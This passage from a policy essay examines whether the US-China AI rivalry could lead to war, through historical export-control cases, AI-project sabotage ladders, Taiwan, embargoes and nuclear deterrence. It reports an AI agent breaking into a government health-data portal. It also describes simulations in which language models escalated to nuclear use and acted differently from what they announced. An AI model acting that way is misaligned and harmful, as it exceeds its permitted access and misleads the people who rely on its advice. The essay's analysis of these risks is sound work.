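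The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and in August they fought again on the border. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made it known that it would not approve. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October.

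Historians still disagree about whether Moscow intended to strike or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. China agreed to talks, so the threat worked if it was a bluff. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack, and they left Beijing in mid-October, just before the Soviet delegation arrived. If Moscow did intend to strike, it had good reasons not to go ahead. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and might have been able to hit a Soviet city with one of its few weapons. Even a successful strike could have led to a long war along a border of thousands of kilometres.

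Both governments had far stronger forces than China and expected it to become more dangerous. Yet they decided, or at least acted as if they had decided, that a nuclear China was easier to tolerate than the war an attack might start. A history of wars leaves out decisions like these.

### Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949–94

The United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan kept military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The committee met in Paris to agree on lists of goods its members would not sell to the bloc, including computers, telephone equipment and machine tools. It was not based on a treaty and depended on its members' continued consent.

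*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, draws three lessons for the American controls on China. One is that a short list of restricted items tends to grow. During the Cold War, officials began with finished products but later tried to restrict the knowledge of how to design and make them, which also has civilian uses. Presidents added goods to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

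The controls also leaked. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 KGB agents stealing foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Western companies also sold banned goods. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

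The third lesson is that denial can cause quarrels with allies. In 1981 the United States imposed sanctions over martial law in Poland and applied them to European companies that were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts anyway. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse quarrels over China, because it is a far more important trading partner than the Soviet bloc, which never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the CoCom countries' total trade.

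The Soviet Union still never caught up in computing. Lind and Mastanduno blame its economic system more than CoCom's export controls. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and they risked missing them if they stopped to install a new process. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip plant, Western companies had moved on to a better one. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve, adding how many times to turn it, in which direction and that the worker should use both hands. Chinese companies are much better than Soviet factories were at using and improving the technology they obtain, so a leak to China could do more damage to an American lead.

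Some evidence suggests that CoCom nevertheless worked in part. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that it probably held back Soviet military technology. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years in electronics. Engelsberg Ideas judges the Cold War controls more successful, if anything, than Britain's bans. It cites research that found the Cold War controls were one of many things holding back productivity in the Soviet bloc.

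Even the evidence of leaks can support this view. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. If getting round the controls helped the Soviet Union that much, the controls must have been holding it back. But the Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to make the losses look large. Its estimate of the mid-1970s lead was also at least twice Mountain's, so neither figure can be very precise.

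CoCom's members and the Soviet Union spent these decades in a standoff. The controls probably made the Soviet forces less capable than they would have been, but the Soviet Union was still dangerous and had more nuclear warheads than the United States by the end of the 1970s. The controls outlasted the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

### Encryption

Encryption turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were 40 bits long, while American versions of the same software had 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French student used about 120 workstations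 to break a message with a 40-bit key in eight days.

The controls failed because strong encryption was easy to copy. The mathematics was in published papers, and people could send a program across the world in minutes. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the program's code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into computers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

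American software companies complained that restrictions on exporting encryption lost them sales and protected nothing. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, and that October it chose a method designed by two Belgians as the new American encryption standard.

The controls did have an effect while they lasted. Many foreigners used the weak versions of popular American programs because they were the easiest to get, which presumably helped American eavesdroppers. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using weak keys left over from the export rules.

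A column in Daily Maverick (2025) cites encryption, satellites and AI chips to argue that countries always build what others withhold, and do it "better, faster, cheaper". This is true of encryption but too strong as a general rule, because the Soviet Union never built better computers than the West.

Controls on hardware in the same decade had mixed results. The United States restricted exports of computers above a performance threshold, but buyers got round the limit by combining several weaker chips, according to CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures*. Officials also had to keep raising the threshold because ordinary chips were improving. CEPA counts a few successes, such as parts for military jet engines, where the controls protected the knowledge of how to make the parts as well as the parts themselves. By this comparison, AI model weights resemble encryption software,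 because anyone who has them can copy them, while the machines that make advanced chips are more like jet engine parts.

### Satellite navigation

The United States let everyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) but kept control of it. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces used a better signal, and the United States could also jam the civilian one over a war zone.

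The European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002. The Pentagon had urged European defence ministers to oppose it, and President Chirac of France had warned that without it Europe would become a vassal of the United States. Galileo began service in 2016, and its cost eventually passed €10 billion. Fear of losing GPS was only one of the Europeans' reasons for building it, as they also hoped to create jobs and sell receivers.

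China began developing its BeiDou navigation system in 1994. A retired Chinese officer later said that China lost track of two missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996, and that the military suspected the United States of interfering with GPS. Nobody has confirmed the story. The incident came too late to explain why the project began, but it may have made it more urgent. China launched its first navigation satellites in 2000 and completed a worldwide system in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational.

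Unlike the countries in the other cases, Europe and China could still use GPS while they built replacements for it. They paid for their own systems because the United States might cut them off, and its decision to improve the civilian signal in 2000 did not change their minds. A country that can rent American AI today may build its own for the same reason. But because GPS kept working, Europe and China had no need to hurry and no reason to fight.

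American rules on exporting satellites did more obvious harm to American business. Foreign manufacturers began to design satellites without American parts, and Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

### The seven cases compared

The table adds the three cases that ended in war or attack.

| Case | What the leader or attacker denied | Time to copy or replace it | Nuclear risk | Outcome |
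|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's bans, 1696–1843 | Machines, tools and skilled workers | About 10 years for the water frame to reach France | None | Catch-up, then repeal |
| Germany, 1914 | Nothing important | Does not apply | None | War |
| Japan, 1940–41 | Oil, metals and most trade | No replacement for the oil before stocks ran out | None | War |
| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Bomb designs and materials | 4 years | Only the United States had the bomb | Catch-up, then standoff |
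| CoCom, 1949–94 | Computers, machine tools and know-how | Soviet Union stayed years behind in microelectronics | Both sides had the bomb from 1949 | Standoff until the Soviet collapse |
| Strikes on Iraq and Iran, 1981–2026 | Nuclear weapons, by force | Iraq had no bomb 10 years later; estimates for Iran in 2025 ran from months to 2 years | Only the attackers had the bomb | Limited attacks, then a wider war with Iran |
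| Encryption and GPS, 1990s onwards | Strong encryption; control of satellite navigation | A few years for encryption; 21 to 25 years for navigation | Low, since neither dispute came near to fighting | Catch-up |

Seven well-known cases are enough to establish that denial does not always lead to war. They cannot be used to estimate how likely war is, and they differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Among the states that were denied access by trade rules or secrecy, only Japan responded by attacking. It was also the only one that was about to run out of something essential, could not make it at home and could hope to seize it. That fits the theory of preventive war, though one case is not enough to confirm it.

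The effect of nuclear weapons is harder to judge. No nuclear power in these cases attacked another to stop it from catching up, though Moscow may have come close in 1969. The Soviet Union also had reason to think it could catch up or at least keep pace, and that might have kept it from attacking even without the bomb.

None of these technologies did much to speed up its own development, so when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, it was only about four years behind. If AI speeds up AI research, the same delay could leave a rival much further behind, and the historical cases would understate both the leader's advantage and the rival's fear.

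## Routes from rivalry to fighting

A government that fears falling behind can start with a step far short of war, such as hacking a laboratory or delaying goods at customs. It may intend to go no further, and fighting may start only because of how the other side responds. Four sequences seem most plausible between the United States and China: sabotage of AI projects, a crisis over Taiwan, an embargo that spreads to ships, and an AI accident that one side mistakes for an attack. None has happened in full between the two countries, but parts of each have happened somewhere.

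### Sabotage that grows

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (a safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of a data company) argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so other states would have a reason to disable the project in either case. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

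They describe a ladder of measures, which a state climbs when the gentler ones fail.

| Step | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Spying | Finds out how far the rival's project has got |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the work |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or their power supply |
| Strikes | Uses missiles or other weapons on data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

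The ladder is supposed to keep the peace without a treaty. A state that knows its rivals will disable any bid for dominance has no reason to make one, so the contest stalls. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, because that would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

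But the ladder of escalation could also lead to war. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has put thousands of AI systems to work on designing their successors without human involvement. China secretly slows the work. The company's next model disappoints, and its engineers suspect sabotage, though they can't be sure, because training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. The company tightens its security, and Washington retaliates against a Chinese laboratory. China's spies can now see less, but its fear is as great as ever. Force is most likely at this point, when China's quiet methods no longer work and it can only accept the American project or attack openly.

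Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country might hide its data centres or spread its training across many sites. Even if outsiders could see the project, they might not be able to judge how dangerous its AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same objection. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early.

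It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis replies that companies automate their research gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to object. He also thinks a state that waited for full automation might have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

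Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers can restore a saved copy of their model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

Rehman and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage may give a state little incentive to stop, because giving up its project loses it about as much as having the project sabotaged. If success is worth 100 and a lost project is worth 0, a state that stops gets 0, while one that carries on with a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage can expect 10. The threat deters it only if an attack would also cause it other losses of more than about 11. Abecassis also argues, on different grounds, that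 a threat merely to delay the project is too weak, so the deterring state would have to threaten broader punishment, which makes war more likely.

The attacker also has to fear retaliation, possibly nuclear. Wildeford and Delaney read America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. In that case they would not carry out a threat to attack, and Washington might not believe the threat.

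Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They say most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. Red lines need not be exact. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Even a state that refused to stop would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to allow inspections would warn others of its intentions.

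Defenders of MAIM reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because sabotage works by disabling the project, so it can succeed even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would be ineffective, but anonymous sabotage increases the danger of war because the victim will still blame someone, and may blame the wrong country. IAPS notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. If Russia did so in secret, Washington might retaliate against China.

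Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they described as ongoing in September 2025. By then Iran's enemies had moved from spying and sabotage to bombing, and the wider war of 2026 followed five months later. The case supports the prediction that states will move up the escalation ladder, but it counts against the claim that the ladder is stable. Attackers would have more reason to stop at a low level if the target had nuclear weapons, and Root's model of continuing mutual sabotage also allows for attackers stopping there.

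The same war included what appear to be the first military strikes on a large cloud company's data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. Its Emirati network had three separate zones so that customers' services could keep running if one failed, but the strikes badly impaired two. Banks and consumer apps lost service, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

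Cheap drones can evidently put a data centre out of action. But the centres they hit were general-purpose, and customers who had prepared could run their software elsewhere. A training project concentrated on one huge site would be harder to move. The strikes came during a war, so nobody can infer from them whether attacking a data centre would start one.

This sequence could stop if the leader's advantage stays too small to be worth fighting over, or if the attacker decides that a few months' delay doesn't justify the risk. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making attacks less tempting by helping the AI industry to survive them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centres to remain vulnerable, because a state that protects its project looks as if it is preparing to dominate. Which approach is better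 depends on whether rivals are more afraid of sabotage of their own projects or of the other side winning. Protection reassures them about sabotage, but it also removes their last means, short of war, of preventing the other side from winning.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The claim is much older than AI, but the rivalry over AI has made Taiwan more important to both sides, because the factories that make the best American-designed chips are there, across a narrow strait from the Chinese mainland.

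Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the Chinese and American governments a reason for caution. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output. It put the loss at nearly 17 per cent of output for China and nearly 7 per cent for the United States. China still buys large quantities of Taiwanese chips that American rules do not restrict, and its factories put many of them into phones and computers for export.

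American controls on the most advanced chips reduce how much China would lose if Taiwan stopped making them. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until the United States cut it off in 2020, and the foundry rules of November 2026 close more of the remaining routes to those chips. If Taiwan's factories stopped work, American AI companies would now suffer far more than Chinese ones.

An invented example shows how this could tempt Beijing. Suppose American firms add 12 units of computing power a year, 10 of them from Taiwan, while Chinese firms add 2, one from Taiwan and one made at home. The United States is adding six times as much as China. If Taiwan's factories closed, the United States would add only twice as much, but China would lose half its supply. If American controls had already stopped China from buying the Taiwanese unit, the closure would cut the American advantage from twelvefold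 to twofold, and China would lose no AI chips. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so the American lead in total computing power would shrink more slowly.

In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China would gain nothing by capturing them. Such a threat might deter a government that wanted the chips, but it would do little to deter one that mainly wanted its rival to lose them.

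Dependence on Taiwanese chips gives the United States a reason both to avoid a war over Taiwan and to join one. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. If its lead in AI rested on Taiwanese factories, a president would find it harder to stay out. As TSMC makes more advanced chips in Arizona, that reason to intervene will weaken. A Chinese leader might then see a reason to wait, while Taiwan would worry that the United States was losing interest in protecting it.

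A Taiwanese step towards independence, a large American arms sale, or intelligence that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI could trigger a crisis. Short of invading, China could have its coastguard insist on inspecting ships bound for Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Chip factories, which use a great deal of electricity, would soon run short of power. The United States might respond by escorting tankers. One side would probably use force when a captain refused to stop, or when an American escort and a Chinese patrol met and neither gave way.

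China could still retreat at that stage by describing the inspections as a customs matter and declaring them complete. It would have good reasons to retreat, since an invasion across the strait would be extremely difficult, the war might become nuclear, and China's own chip industry is growing. Chips are more likely to affect when China acts and whether the United States joins in than whether China wants the island.

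### An embargo that spreads to ships

Trade restrictions can also lead to fighting without a quarrel over territory. In the autumn of 2025 the United States and China went through the early stages of such an escalation in about a month. The United States extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, and ten days later China widened its rare-earth controls. On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Four days later each country began charging special fees to ships linked to the other. The United States had been planning its fees since April, and China introduced its own in direct response. The truce of 30 October suspended these measures.

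Governments also took control of a company and seized goods that autumn. On 30 September the Netherlands took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, because it feared losing the company's technology and production. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within days, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. That month, according to the Wall Street Journal, American forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and removed goods with possible military uses bound from China to Iran, but China did not respond with force.

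If the extended truce lapsed in January 2027, China might stop nearly all exports of rare earths, and American makers of motors and missiles would begin to run out of magnets. Washington could retaliate by banning spare parts for the foreign machines in China's chip factories and freezing the dollar accounts of Chinese banks. China might take over American-owned plants. American ships might then stop vessels suspected of carrying banned goods, and China might send warships to protect them. Both governments would have relied on administrative and financial measures until then, but once armed crews met at sea, a local commander could start the shooting.

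International law generally treats a blockade as an act of war, which is partly why President Kennedy called his 1962 blockade of Cuba a "quarantine". Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, and the crisis ended without a battle. The blockade was still extremely dangerous, because American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

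An embargo is most dangerous when it covers goods that a country cannot do without for long. China imports about 70 per cent of its oil, most of it by sea. Cutting that supply would give its leaders a deadline like the one Japan's leaders faced in 1941, though China has large stocks, pipelines from Russia and a growing number of electric vehicles. A chip embargo on its own creates no such deadline. A blockade would also be a poor way to enforce a chip embargo, because a single cargo aircraft can carry hundreds of AI servers.

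Escalation is limited mainly because each measure also hurts the country that imposes it. American farmers and chip designers lose sales, as do Chinese magnet makers. In 2025 both governments chose measures that they could suspend with a signature, and then did. The key warning sign would be a move from withholding goods to taking them, because capturing a ship or confiscating a factory is harder to reverse, and deaths cannot be undone.

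### An AI intrusion mistaken for an attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). CSIS's *Red Kraken* discusses another case, in which OpenAI models broke into an outside company during a test.

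Australia is an American ally, and nobody there had reason to think the United States was attacking it. Suppose instead that the agent had broken into the network of a Chinese hospital or power company during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would trace the break-in to an American company that also works for the Pentagon. Washington would deny responsibility. But if OpenAI hadn't yet told American officials what had happened, the denial would be a guess, and China would have little reason to believe it.

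The same signs of an attack justify different conclusions in calm and tense times. Suppose an AI accident would produce the signs of a serious attack in one month out of a hundred. In a quiet period, when a real attack might come in one month out of a thousand, Chinese officials who saw the signs should put the chance of a real attack at about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when a real attack might come in one month out of twenty, they should put it at about 83 per cent. Even if they reasoned correctly, they could still retaliate for an accident, because the chance that an accident had caused the signs would be about 17 per cent.

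China might respond with an intrusion of its own, shut down the networks it believed the Americans were using, and put its forces on alert. The United States would detect the alert by satellite but would not know the reason for it. Fighting would start if either side decided that the intrusions were meant to blind it before a larger attack and launched a preemptive attack, even though the other side had no such plan.

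Most intrusions would never get that far. Governments routinely tolerate foreign hacking, and stealing medical records does not threaten a country's missile forces. In the worst case, an AI agent would enter a system that matters in war, such as an electricity grid or a satellite control system, at a very bad moment. Disclosing the intrusion promptly would help a great deal, and three months is far too slow. CSIS recommends that American intelligence agencies keep AI experts on staff or within easy reach to help explain an incident before officials decide what it means.

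Military AI could leave people less time to decide how to respond to a threat. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons set off an unintended escalation. It also mentions planners who rely on recommendations from AI they do not understand. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to do. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. An automatic response would have left him no time to make that judgment.

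Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply a similar argument to smaller wars that draw in great powers on opposite sides. They attribute the fact that such conflicts never grew into a superpower war during the Cold War partly to direct communication, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines and decisions that could take hours. Their model multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join in, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. If faster weapons cut the success rate of those efforts from 95 to 90 per cent, the chance of failure doubles, and so does the risk. These percentages are illustrative, since Kempkey and colleagues judge only the likely direction of each change, not its size. They also note that AI could help governments manage a crisis.

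### What simulations add

None of these routes has led to a war between the two countries, so researchers have tried to act them out. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said this had become a greater concern over time.

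RAND has run exercises in which players advise the American government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency* covers four runs of another exercise, about a massive cyberattack whose source is hard to identify.

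These games can reveal options and misunderstandings that planners had missed, but they are a poor way to measure how likely a war is. The designers choose the scenario and the rules, the players know they are in a game about the dangers of AI, and nobody dies if they give bad advice. Still, belief in a first-mover advantage made people more aggressive, as the theory of preventive war predicts.

AI models can play many more games than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two imaginary nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level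 choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was changed knew it was an accident.

Payne found preventive reasoning in every game in which a rising power challenged a declining one. Claude, for instance, wrote of having "limited time before my position deteriorates further". Across the whole tournament, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

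This is weak evidence about human leaders. "Every one" means at most six games, since only nine had no deadline and at least three of those were about alliances. The instructions also supplied much of the reasoning. They told the declining power that appearing weak would speed up its decline, and the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order. The scoring rewarded aggression too, because the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner.

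Payne considers whether the Cold War setting steered the models, and replies that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This is a fair defence of his findings about how the models differ, but not of his findings about preventive reasoning, which appeared in all the power-transition games. The models had also learned from human writing about strategy, so they may have been repeating the theory the games were supposed to test.

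Human leaders have behaved differently in the most important respect, as no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but adds that people may not have faced enough pressure yet. He also cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to national security experts and language models. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

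The results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost every one it played against other models. With a deadline, it would launch large nuclear attacks, and it won three-quarters of its games. A leader who asked such a model what to do before a rival pulled ahead might get far more dangerous advice than one who described the same rivalry without a deadline.

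## Why the contest might settle into a long standoff

A follower that can neither catch up nor win a war may still be able to hold out. Its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack, and because it controls goods the leader needs, the leader would hurt itself by cutting it off completely. The leader's nuclear weapons and control of goods the follower needs restrain the follower in the same way. How long a standoff lasted would depend mainly on whether AI could overcome either side's nuclear weapons, and partly on how soon each side could do without the other's goods.

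### What a leader would need to escape retaliation

A country has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to take this capability away. An attacker could destroy the weapons before anyone launches them, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. No single method is likely to stop every weapon, so the attacker would have to combine them within minutes and be confident beforehand that the combination would work.

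Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

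China and Russia also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI can search satellite images for these trucks far faster than human analysts, which shrinks the area an attacker has to bomb. China and Russia can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires AI as good as the leading country's.

Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that tells them what to do if the government is destroyed. An attacker also can't try out its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

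Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. The warheads travel among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

### Why stopping almost every warhead is not enough

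Suppose the follower has 200 warheads, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, by any of these methods. On average, two warheads get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 200 are stopped is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
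| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

If the follower builds another 200 warheads, the 13 per cent falls to less than 2 per cent. The leader also cannot be sure which row of the table applies, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack.

In practice, failures would be linked. If all 200 warheads were on one submarine and the leader had a 99 per cent chance of sinking it in time, the leader would have a 1 per cent chance of being hit by all 200. On average, two warheads would still get through. Linked failures therefore make complete success more likely but make failure far worse.

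*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble pays. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself, the prize has to be worth more than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Ignoring I, a 13 per cent chance of success means the prize must be worth about six and a half times the damage from retaliation. At 82 per cent, it must be worth only about a fifth of the damage. The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it unable to strike back. But this argument assumes AGI can defeat nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

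The formula also treats all retaliation as equally bad. Winter-Levy explains that most academic specialists come close to this view, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long believed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to limit the damage is worth having. A leader who thought this way might take risks in a crisis that the academics would consider mad.

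### Whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons

In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon makes the fullest case that AI could not guarantee the success of a disarming strike, which aims to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and the defender can keep adding more. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If it made missile defence nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. A general can also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result without information it has no way to get. Fearon thinks that only something like mind control would make an attacker sure of success.

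His example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

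The auction protects a state's independence better than its lesser interests, because few governments would risk annihilation over a foreign market or an uninhabited reef. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" to mean the power to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, though such an attack might well provoke nuclear retaliation. They think AI might even give one state a "strategic monopoly" by locating rivals' submarines and mobile launchers or providing an impenetrable missile defence.

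Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this likely. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He argues that a two-year lead in superintelligence would be enough, and that a lead of a few months might be. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours.

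The coalition lost 31 tanks in that war, though, and no government could accept the loss of 31 cities in the same way. Aschenbrenner also cites the interception of 99 per cent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched at Israel in 2024. The other 1 per cent, about three weapons, would have been catastrophic if they had been nuclear. IAPS expects that trying to block missile launchers with the tiny drones would still leave perhaps dozens of warheads ready to fire.

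A more careful argument for worry, made by Pimpale (2026) in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is that AI could make defence much cheaper. Nuclear deterrence has survived partly because defence is so expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the follower can add missiles more cheaply than the leader can stop them. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage passes to the leader. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the engineering and paperwork that make weapons expensive. He also expects satellites to spot submarines with radar and lasers, although the lasers need clear weather and only underwater drones could track a submarine for long.

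However, the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but he predicts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

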